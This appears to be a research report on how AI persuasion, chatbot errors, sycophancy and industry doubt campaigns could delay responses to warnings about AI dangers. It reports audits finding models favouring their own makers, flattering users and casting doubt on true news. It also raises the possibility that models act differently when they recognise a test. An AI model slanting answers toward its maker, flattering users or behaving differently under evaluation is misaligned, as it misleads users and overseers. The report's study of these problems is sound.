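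In *Just the Facts*, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points when people knew the AI's purpose and by 10.9 points when they didn't. But the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if knowing the purpose reduced the effect by more than about half, so it could easily have missed a reduction as large as DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28%.

A defence that weakens all messages equally leaves people closer to what they thought before, which helps only when the misleading messages are stronger than the accurate ones. Suppose misleading AI messages would lower support for a justified restriction by 10 points and accurate ones would raise it by 6. Halving both effects reduces the net loss from 4 points to 2. If the two sizes were swapped, the same defence would halve a 4-point gain.

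A better defence would help people tell a charitable appeal from a money-seeking one. Fan and colleagues found a hint that training does this. Among participants who agreed to pay, trained ones gave more to the charity (about $72 compared with $63) and less to the money-seeking chatbot ($43 compared with $61). The sums were hypothetical, though, and the comparison leaves out everyone who refused.

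### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, drew wide attention to the use of persuasive AI to correct false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. The researchers told a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot to argue against the theory and gave it the explanation so that it could answer each person's own reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

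Nieman Lab reported that the 2,190 participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted undiminished for at least two months. By contrast, the effect of AI on policy opinions more than halved within a month. The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

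Overlapping teams later extended the method. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues applied it to antisemitism in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, and Hopkins, Costello and colleagues applied it to election denial in *Dialogues on Democracy*. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations worked equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

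Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that encouraged believers to think about the uncertainties in their theory, and their conviction weakened. Conviction also weakened among people who reflected on their beliefs without a chatbot, which is a reason for modesty about the AI's role.

*Just the Facts* used two experiments with 2,193 Americans to investigate what makes the method work. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100 in the first experiment. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard conversation. Cutting the AI's replies to about half their length did not detectably weaken the effect.

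The second experiment compared a chatbot conversation with a single written message tailored to the participant's reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 in a control group. People with low trust in AI changed their minds somewhat less than others. Combining this experiment with the two from 2024, the researchers estimated an effect of 10.7 points even for people well below average in trust. This suggests that accurate facts still persuade fairly well when people distrust AI in general, but the chatbot in these studies had not been accused of political bias.

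The benefit may not extend beyond the claim discussed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people who had talked to an AI about false claims didn't become better at spotting such claims on their own. Each new misreading of a warning would therefore need its own correction.

### Beliefs about events a week old

An AI arguing about an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of published rebuttals, but after a new warning about an AI danger there may be none, and people have to interpret the event within days. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiments to that situation.

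The first experiment took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy. The second took place 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042. Participants talked to a Gemini model that argued against their theory, read a list of 15 fact-checked points, or chatted with the model about cats and dogs.

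A conversation of about seven minutes lowered belief in the participant's theory by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, compared with the chat about pets. These effects are about half the size of the one *Just the Facts* found for established theories in its second experiment. The conversation also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did.

The public knew almost nothing about Trump's attacker at the time, so the model had few facts to use. It more often advised caution while evidence was scarce, asked questions that prompted people to reflect, and pointed them to credible sources. It didn't raise trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case the model argued much as it did against older theories and raised trust in the official explanation by 5 points.

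Advising caution is sensible when a rumour is probably false, but it could delay the response to a true warning. Suppose a whistleblower claims in January that a company is hiding the network test. The claim looks much like a new conspiracy theory because it alleges a secret and has little public evidence behind it. A chatbot that recommended patience and official sources would help the company hide the result. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies, and they hope that AI would fail to debunk those if evidence is available, but there may be very little evidence in the first days after a warning.

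The model can also be wrong about recent facts. In 34 conversations about Kirk, it claimed that he hadn't been murdered. An assistant that has no information about a week-old test result could similarly assure an official that the test hadn't happened.

The lasting effects were mixed. Two months later, after a second gunman was caught near Trump, people who had taken part in the first debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

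### AI agents that speak for the public

AI could also help a government find out what the public wants while there is still time to act on it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then represents that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

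In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities on AI policy topics such as privacy. Each person tried three methods in random order: joining the discussion, sending an agent in their place, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. No other humans took part in the discussions. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 with the agent and 6.1 with the single AI. They thought the agents' discussion was about as fair as one they had joined themselves.

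Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction, perceived fairness and how much participants' own preferences changed. They didn't test whether the budgets were good, whether the method saved time compared with a citizens' assembly, or whether it would help a government respond to a warning. Participants changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average after sending an agent and by 15.4 after speaking for themselves, so the process influenced the opinions it was collecting.

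A separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions showed how people could manipulate such a system. Agents gained influence when they were told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models. An organised group that learned this could shift a policy towards its own preferences without persuading anybody. In an earlier test, by contrast, agents writing open-ended rules for groups of AI systems agreed at the first opportunity, which would hide real disagreement from the officials reading the result.

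### Defences for a hurried official

Survey participants read a notice and then talked to a chatbot straight away, with nothing else to do. Orchinik and Rand measured the effect of their notice only once, right after the conversation, so it is unclear how long it would keep working. An official who uses an AI assistant every day would see the same notice hundreds of times. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers about possible errors barely reduced trust in AI answers, and suggests that people may come to treat repeated, standard notices as a routine part of the screen. A notice also does nothing for an official who only reads a colleague's summary of what the chatbot said.

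Training is a better fit, because it takes only 15 minutes and officials can do it before any warning arrives. But its effect would need to last for months, and it might make officials slower to accept true warnings as well as false reassurances. An office could reduce that risk by asking suppliers to disclose their assistants' instructions, so that staff could judge each system instead of distrusting all of them.

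Correction is probably the best approach for a busy official. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message kept about 79% of the effect of a conversation, so one page that answers her specific doubt about the January test might achieve most of what a conversation would. An AI needn't write it, since the paper suggests that humans might be just as effective with comparable evidence. The people who ran the test already have that evidence and could write the page if their company lets them share it.

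## Audits and user studies of chatbots as advisers

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told a chatbot which side to argue. Someone who hears a warning about AI is more likely to ask an ordinary assistant what it means. Nobody has told that assistant to persuade her, but its answer can still leave her with the wrong idea.

Errors, bias and over-reliance can all occur without anyone intending them. An error is a wrong answer, such as a false date or a citation to a page that doesn't support the claim. Bias is a lean in one direction across many answers, each of which may be defensible by itself. Reliance is how far users accept answers without checking them, and it becomes over-reliance when they accept more than the assistant's accuracy justifies. Deliberate manipulation requires an intent to bypass the user's judgement.

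### How accurately assistants report the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest studies of chatbot accuracy. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

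That figure overstates how often the assistants got the facts wrong. The most common significant problem was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant inaccuracies and 14% lacked important context. Gemini also raised the total, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with 30% to 37% for the others. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication.

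Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Questions about a new AI warning are more like the earthquake question, because the facts change from day to day.

Newer systems do better with recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC stories published the same day. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. Scores were 16% to 17% lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. The BBC is also easier to find online than most sources, so the chatbots may do worse on other news.

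Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions scored 19% to 70% when the questions contained a small false detail, and the weakest one accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. This matters for warnings because people often hear rumours first. An official who has heard that the January network test was only a simulation might ask a chatbot what the simulation showed and get an answer that confirms her mistake.

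Summarising an article already on the screen is a relatively easy task for an AI assistant. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, collected 41,331 summaries of American news articles from the assistants built into the Chrome, Edge and Comet browsers. A language model then compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest added something that wasn't in the article. At those rates, about one in four ten-sentence summaries would include a contradiction.

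Xia and colleagues also found that the summaries were calmer than the articles. Among articles that expressed anger, 56.1% got a less angry summary, and among those that expressed fear, 21.2% got a less fearful one. The effect on fear was less consistent, since 11.7% of articles without fear got a summary that expressed some. The researchers count a calmer tone as an improvement, and for most political news it probably is. But a report of a real danger may be alarming for good reason, and a factually accurate summary could still make the danger seem smaller.

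Audits also need to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. So an official who switches from a chatbot back to web search might be worse informed.

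### How models discuss their makers' controversies

When people ask an assistant about an AI warning, the warning often concerns the company that made the assistant. *Corporate Loyalty*, an audit by Finke and Casper (September 2026), tested whether models answer more favourably when a story embarrasses their own maker.

They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News, and added some that AI policy and journalism experts suggested. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, with 25 prompts. One prompt asked for a summary. Others asked whether the story was accurate, whether the user should boycott the company, or whether regulators should do more.

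Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on wording, content and completeness. For a story about xAI, the researchers could compare xAI's Grok models with other companies' models. They also adjusted for some models being more favourable to every company, some stories being less serious, and some prompts and judges producing higher scores. They call the remaining extra favourability towards a model's own maker "partiality". A value of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about other companies.

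| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the last three are consistent with no partiality. On the judges' five-point scale, the gap is roughly 0.6 points for xAI and 0.15 to 0.2 for OpenAI and Anthropic. Finke and Casper argue that these gaps understate the problem, because no usable model could come near the extremes of the scale. Even so, someone reading a single answer would not notice the smaller gaps.

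The measure is relative, and the researchers had no independent account of how serious each story was, so the gap could mean that Grok is too kind to xAI, that its rivals are too harsh, or both. They also scored only the answers and didn't test whether those answers changed readers' opinions.

A keyword search found signs that Anthropic's models doubted whether a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, but only 9% of those about other companies. This method is crude, and the difference may be partly because some stories broke after the models' training ended. The partiality scores barely changed when Finke and Casper adjusted for that. Still, an assistant that can't check the news might cast doubt on a true report of a new incident, as Gemini did with the murder of Charlie Kirk.

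Two of the Claude models sometimes told users that Anthropic had made them and that users should give their answers less weight for that reason. No other model in the audit did this.

### Intention, accident or the model's own goal

Finke and Casper leave open why four companies' models showed partiality, and they discuss three explanations that could overlap.

One explanation is that a company deliberately made its model protective of the company. People who suggest this point to the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which includes a passage on being cautious about causing reputational harm to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since the passage is about harm from Claude's own actions and doesn't cover how to discuss bad news.

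A company could also produce the bias by accident, for instance by training on text in which its employees speak well of it. A model that knows who made it might also have come to favour its maker's reputation as a means to its own ends, although nobody trained it to. The audit contains no direct evidence for this last possibility, which would be the most worrying because the company might not know about it.

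The lean would clearly be deliberate manipulation by people only if they had designed it. If the model had developed such a goal by itself, whether this counted as manipulation would depend on whether models can have intentions, which is disputed. An accidental lean would be a bias, and better training data might remove it. Users can't tell from the answers which of these happened, and the audit wasn't designed to find out, so Finke and Casper ask the companies to investigate and publish how they shape what their models say about them.

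The newest model from each of the four companies was that company's least partial, or tied for least partial, although the improvement was sometimes tiny (0.031 for GPT-5.5 against 0.032 for the much older GPT-4o). Training may be getting better, or the pattern may be chance. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test, in which case their everyday answers could be more partial than their answers in the audit.

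### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It differs from partiality because its direction depends on the user. A sycophantic assistant would give an official who doubts a warning reasons for doubt, but might give a worried colleague reasons to worry.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

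The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. Companies that train models on user ratings therefore have little incentive to remove the flattery, as Barnes expected in 2021.

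Everyone in that experiment talked to an AI, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they had been wrong. The experiment also concerned quarrels with friends and relatives, which differ greatly from judgements about AI dangers. The closest parallel is an official who has postponed a decision about an AI danger and asks a chatbot whether that was reasonable.

In contrast, a voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, published in October 2026, found that sycophantic conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions no more and no less than other conversations with it. The 616 participants either talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, or recorded their own views. Another model classified 98% of the conversations as sycophantic when GPT-4o had no assigned position, and about 87% when it had one. Participants felt that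 GPT-4o agreed with them more and was more persuasive when it was sycophantic.

This result is weaker than it sounds because only about one conversation in eleven was free of sycophancy, which left few to compare, and the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random. They estimated that its effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about half a point on an 11-point scale. The chatbot without an assigned position shifted opinions by 0.37 points, and sycophancy could have had an effect that large without the study detecting it.

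Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own conduct after a chatbot had endorsed it, whereas Frantzi and colleagues asked about a political question on which GPT-4o often validated the user while arguing for a different position. Flattery alone may do little to change a political opinion but still make people more comfortable with an assistant that leans one way. This would matter if the lean favoured the assistant's maker, but neither study tested flattery combined with such a lean.

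### How much people check

Trust in AI summaries is high given the error rates. BBC research cited by the EBU and BBC found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, rising to almost half of those under 35. The assistants also give users few signs of when to be careful, and declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full EBU and BBC study.

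People may see no need to check a chatbot's answer when it sounds confident. Forum AI, a start-up, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported in May 2026 that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. According to the start-up, the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these findings need independent confirmation.

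*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, describes how the misplaced trust that worried Barnes might persist. People who catch a model's mistakes in their own field may still believe it in fields they can't check. The review doesn't measure how often this happens.

Relying on an assistant isn't always a mistake. A busy official may do better with a summary that is 83% supported than with an article she never opens. She relies on the summary too much if she treats it as a substitute for the article when a decision depends on it.

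### An official asks about her assistant's maker

Suppose the company in the running example tests its model again, and this time the model breaks into a real supplier's computers. A newspaper reports it. An official who has to advise on a restriction pastes the article into her AI assistant, made by the same company, and asks for a summary. The table shows the steps by which this could cause delay.

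| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The summary includes a sentence that the article doesn't support | Xia and colleagues found this for about one sentence in six, though few contradicted the article | Supported |
| The summary makes the incident sound milder | Xia and colleagues found calmer summaries, and Finke and Casper found extra favour towards four of seven makers | Supported on average, but the main partiality scores combine all 25 prompts and don't isolate summaries |
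| She asks whether it is less serious than it sounds, and the assistant agrees | Cheng and colleagues found excessive agreement about personal conduct | Conjecture for incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes refused a similar request in the *Corporate Loyalty* audit |
| She doesn't read the article | Many UK adults trust AI summaries completely | Conjecture for officials |
| She thinks the danger is smaller than she otherwise would have | Frantzi and colleagues found that a chatbot without instructions to persuade shifted opinions on feminism | Conjecture for a mildly slanted summary |
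| The restriction comes later | None of these studies measured institutional decisions | Conjecture |

There is good evidence about what assistants write but little about what officials do with it. An assistant might also describe an incident fairly, and an official might learn about it a week earlier than she would have without a quick summary.

If the later steps happen, a small bias could matter more than a larger number of random errors. In the earlier example of an 11-person committee, each member had a 60% chance of voting for a restriction, and it passed about 75% of the time. If all the members use the same assistant and its slant lowers each one's chance by two points, an illustrative number, the restriction passes about 71% of the time. If unrelated errors instead raise some members' chances by two points and lower others' by the same amount, the result stays close to 75%. A mistake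 that the assistant repeats to every member would act like a bias.

Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers who work on politically sensitive subjects to use AI systems from more than one company, or none. The official could do the same in a minute or two by putting the article into a rival company's assistant, whose maker has no stake in this case. That wouldn't remove weaknesses the assistants share, since all three browsers produced calmer summaries and sycophancy was common across the 11 models. For a decision as important as a restriction, she should also read the article.

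## Campaigns that delayed or reversed a response, before AI and with it

Unlike the experiments and audits, past campaigns against health and environmental rules tried to stop real institutions from acting, so they may show how long organised persuasion can delay action. Any estimate will be rough, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1950s, for example, without the tobacco industry's advertising. The best substitute is to compare cases in which the opposition was stronger with cases in which it was weaker.

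### Tobacco

In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, found that patients with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In December 1953, Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice gave many of them tumours. Newspapers covered the finding widely, and American cigarette sales fell.

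In December 1953, the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed their products did not injure health, that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and that a new industry committee would pay for research. The committee funded real science, but much of it avoided the question of whether smoking causes cancer.

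Tobacco companies could delay a response by keeping the question of whether cigarettes were safe open, without having to prove that they were. In a 1969 memo describing the strategy, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product."

On 11 January 1964, ten years and a week after the advertisement, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee reached this conclusion after about 14 months of work, even though the Surgeon General had let the tobacco industry object to candidates for the committee.

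The government took much longer to decide what to do. Within days, the Federal Trade Commission proposed requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress instead required a mild warning on packets from January 1966, and for several years it barred the commission from requiring one in advertisements. A ban on cigarette commercials on American television and radio took effect in January 1971. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

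In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for half a century, violating a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling. She didn't have to decide how many years the deception had delayed the response to smoking, but a comparison with Britain allows a rough check.

The British health minister, Iain Macleod, publicly accepted a link between smoking and lung cancer in February 1954, a decade before the American committee reported. But Britain didn't ban television commercials for cigarettes until 1965, and warnings appeared on British packets in 1971, five years later than in America. Most British men smoked, tobacco taxes brought in a large share of government revenue, and British companies lobbied too. The American campaign probably caused some of the delay between 1954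 and 1964, but it would be wrong to blame it for all ten years, since early official agreement didn't produce early action in Britain.

 ### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers, who used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, called the theory unproven. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they harmed health. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

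When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on other uses of CFCs in 1980, producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose them, and the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, which made that decision somewhat easier to defend.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than 30%. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, on 16 September 1987. It required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996.

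| Step | Smoking in the United States | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scientific case | 1950 | 1974 |
| Result that alarmed the public | December 1953 | May 1985 |
| Major official review agrees | January 1964 | September 1976 |
| First national measure | January 1966 (packet warning) | 1978 (US ban on most spray cans) |
| Much broader measure | January 1971 (broadcast advertising ban) | September 1987 (treaty) |

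The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper on ozone depletion, and the chemical industry spent much of that time encouraging doubt. The delay was almost as long as the 14 years between the first strong smoking studies and the Surgeon General's report. People often contrast the ozone response with tobacco's long delay, but they count only the 28 months between the report of the ozone hole and the treaty.

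The industry's interest changed. In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont accepted the idea of international limits. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, it could hope to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. Cigarette companies, by contrast, had no substitute to sell, and their customers were addicted. Negotiators signed the treaty before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so complete agreement on the evidence wasn't necessary once the main opponent had stopped opposing limits.

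As with CFCs, a rule costs each AI company less if it also binds all its rivals. But for a company that sells little except AI, the threatened product is most of the business, as it was for cigarette makers.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

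About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repealing net neutrality rules. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), internet providers had paid more than $4 million to "lead generators", marketing firms that were supposed to find real supporters but made up the responses. Investigators found no evidence that the providers knew about the fraud, but the providers had ignored red flags, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

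Even more fake comments, some 9.3 million, supported keeping the rules, and one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of those, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Neither side needed a language model to produce its fake comments.

The commission voted three to two, along party lines, for repeal in December 2017. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had already embraced repeal, so there is little reason to think that the comments changed the outcome. The FCC said in a letter about the comments that it had not relied on any that declared support or opposition without a substantive explanation. A federal appeals court later declined to throw out the repeal as a whole (*Mozilla Corp. v. FCC*, 2019, on Justia).

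The flood of messages didn't slow the commission down, either. It voted about seven months after the proposal. An agency that has made up its mind can ignore millions of messages, but it then ignores the short, genuine ones too. The attorney general's findings came out in May 2021, more than three years after the vote. If a warning interval lasts months, forged messages that take years to expose work as well as genuine ones.

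### AI-written letters to legislators

In 2020 two political scientists, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters as real ones. They had students write letters for and against policies on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, then gave those letters as examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, and had it write its own. They sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

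Kreps and Kriner wrote for Brookings that response rates for the two kinds of letter differed by only 2% overall and didn't differ on three of the six issues. They concluded that legislators are potentially susceptible to misuse of the technology.

This shows that a legislator's office didn't filter out machine-written letters, even from a model that is now very old. It doesn't show that the letters changed anyone's position, since no legislature decided anything as a result, and an office may reply politely to every constituent without weighing what they wrote. Replies still matter because they take staff time and because, as Kreps told The Hill in *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, other studies have found that letters and emails influence the agenda.

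### The Southern California air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted seven to five to reject two rules, 1111 and 1121, meant to cut smog from household heating. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged a fee on each new gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace.

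Southern California's air board rejected pollution rules after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them, whereas a typical agenda item gets a handful. The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database.

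Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes some emails that district staff found strange. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several that seemed to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two said they had sent their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. Clevinger suggested that those three might have forgotten. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were genuine, and the district drew no conclusion.

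It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the letters. Government Technology ran an early version of the newspaper's story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but according to the article, nobody knew how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger later denied that AI wrote the letters but confirmed that CiviClick offers AI-written letters to other clients. CiviClick advertises a message generator that varies the wording automatically, according to Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*.

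Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with an obvious reason to claim a victory, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". The district's spokeswoman wouldn't say whether the campaign had affected the vote.

The rules had plenty of other opponents:

- The region's gas utility had objected openly since at least October 2024, in SoCalGas' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024).
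- Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, after the utility and its allies had lobbied mayors.
- State legislators wrote to the board two days before the vote, in the California Assembly Republican Caucus' *Oppose South Coast Air Quality Management District Proposed Amended Rules* (2025).
- A federal prosecutor warned the board that his office would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

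About 250 people also took part in the board meeting. Many opponents of the rules worried about cost, and some were misinformed. On the eve of the vote, Legal Planet's *These SoCal Clean Air Rules are Being Smeared* (2025) accused opponents of describing fairly moderate rules as a "ban". Before the emails became an issue, lobbying had already led the district to replace a full ban with phased targets, according to The Daily Climate's *Gas industry campaigns against California clean air rule*.

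The emails may have affected the outcome, because two changed votes would have passed the rules, but the evidence shows only that this is plausible. The harm from the decision is easier to estimate. The board sent the rules back to a committee and, when Takemura wrote in 2026, had announced no date for returning to them. The district had expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives between 2027 and 2053. That averages roughly 90 lives for each year of delay, though the rules would have saved fewer in the early years because their targets started low.

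### A year's delay in the Bay Area

The San Francisco Bay Area had already adopted a stricter rule in 2023, requiring replacement water heaters to emit no nitrogen oxides from January 2027, which in practice usually means an electric heat pump. Opponents used another platform, Speak4, which also advertises AI-written letters. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle they hadn't written the letters that carried their names, and that the business group behind the campaign denied using AI. Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) reports that Chevron gave $150,000 to a group accused of using AI against the rule, and that the group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay.

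On 4 November 2026 the board voted 16 to 1 to postpone the requirement to January 2028 and exempt low-income owners and homes where installation is difficult. Staff estimated that the exemptions could prevent about half of the expected pollution cuts, according to Reyes-Velarde's *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters*.

The delay here was exactly one year, but its cause is again uncertain. Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) gives cost and installation problems as the reasons. A heat pump water heater costs about $3,500 more to install than a gas one. A local policy group also told Reyes-Velarde that the exemptions largely matched what environmental groups had asked for, but went further than those groups would have liked. Since both sides raised the same complaint, the board could have acted on it without the forged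 letters.

### California's response to the letters

California acted quickly once the forgery allegations became public. A state senator introduced SB 1159 shortly after the newspaper's story in February 2026, and the legislature passed it in August. The law prohibits people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, but they can still use a chatbot to improve their own letters. It also lets agencies treat messages from bots differently from messages from people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

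If CiviClick's denial is true, this ban wouldn't have covered the campaign that prompted it, although other laws against impersonation might. Agencies also can't discount a machine-written letter unless they recognise it as one, and lawmakers admitted that this is becoming harder. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes similar suspicions in several communities, where officials received a flood of apparently fake messages against renewable energy.

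The clearest sign of delay in these reports comes from Vacaville, a small city in California. Its vice mayor told the Los Angeles Times that AI-generated requests for public records were slowing the city's answers to residents' legitimate requests. The AI-generated requests could use up officials' time without persuading them of anything.

### How users brought back GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Users protested at once. One wrote, in a widely shared post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Others cancelled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025).

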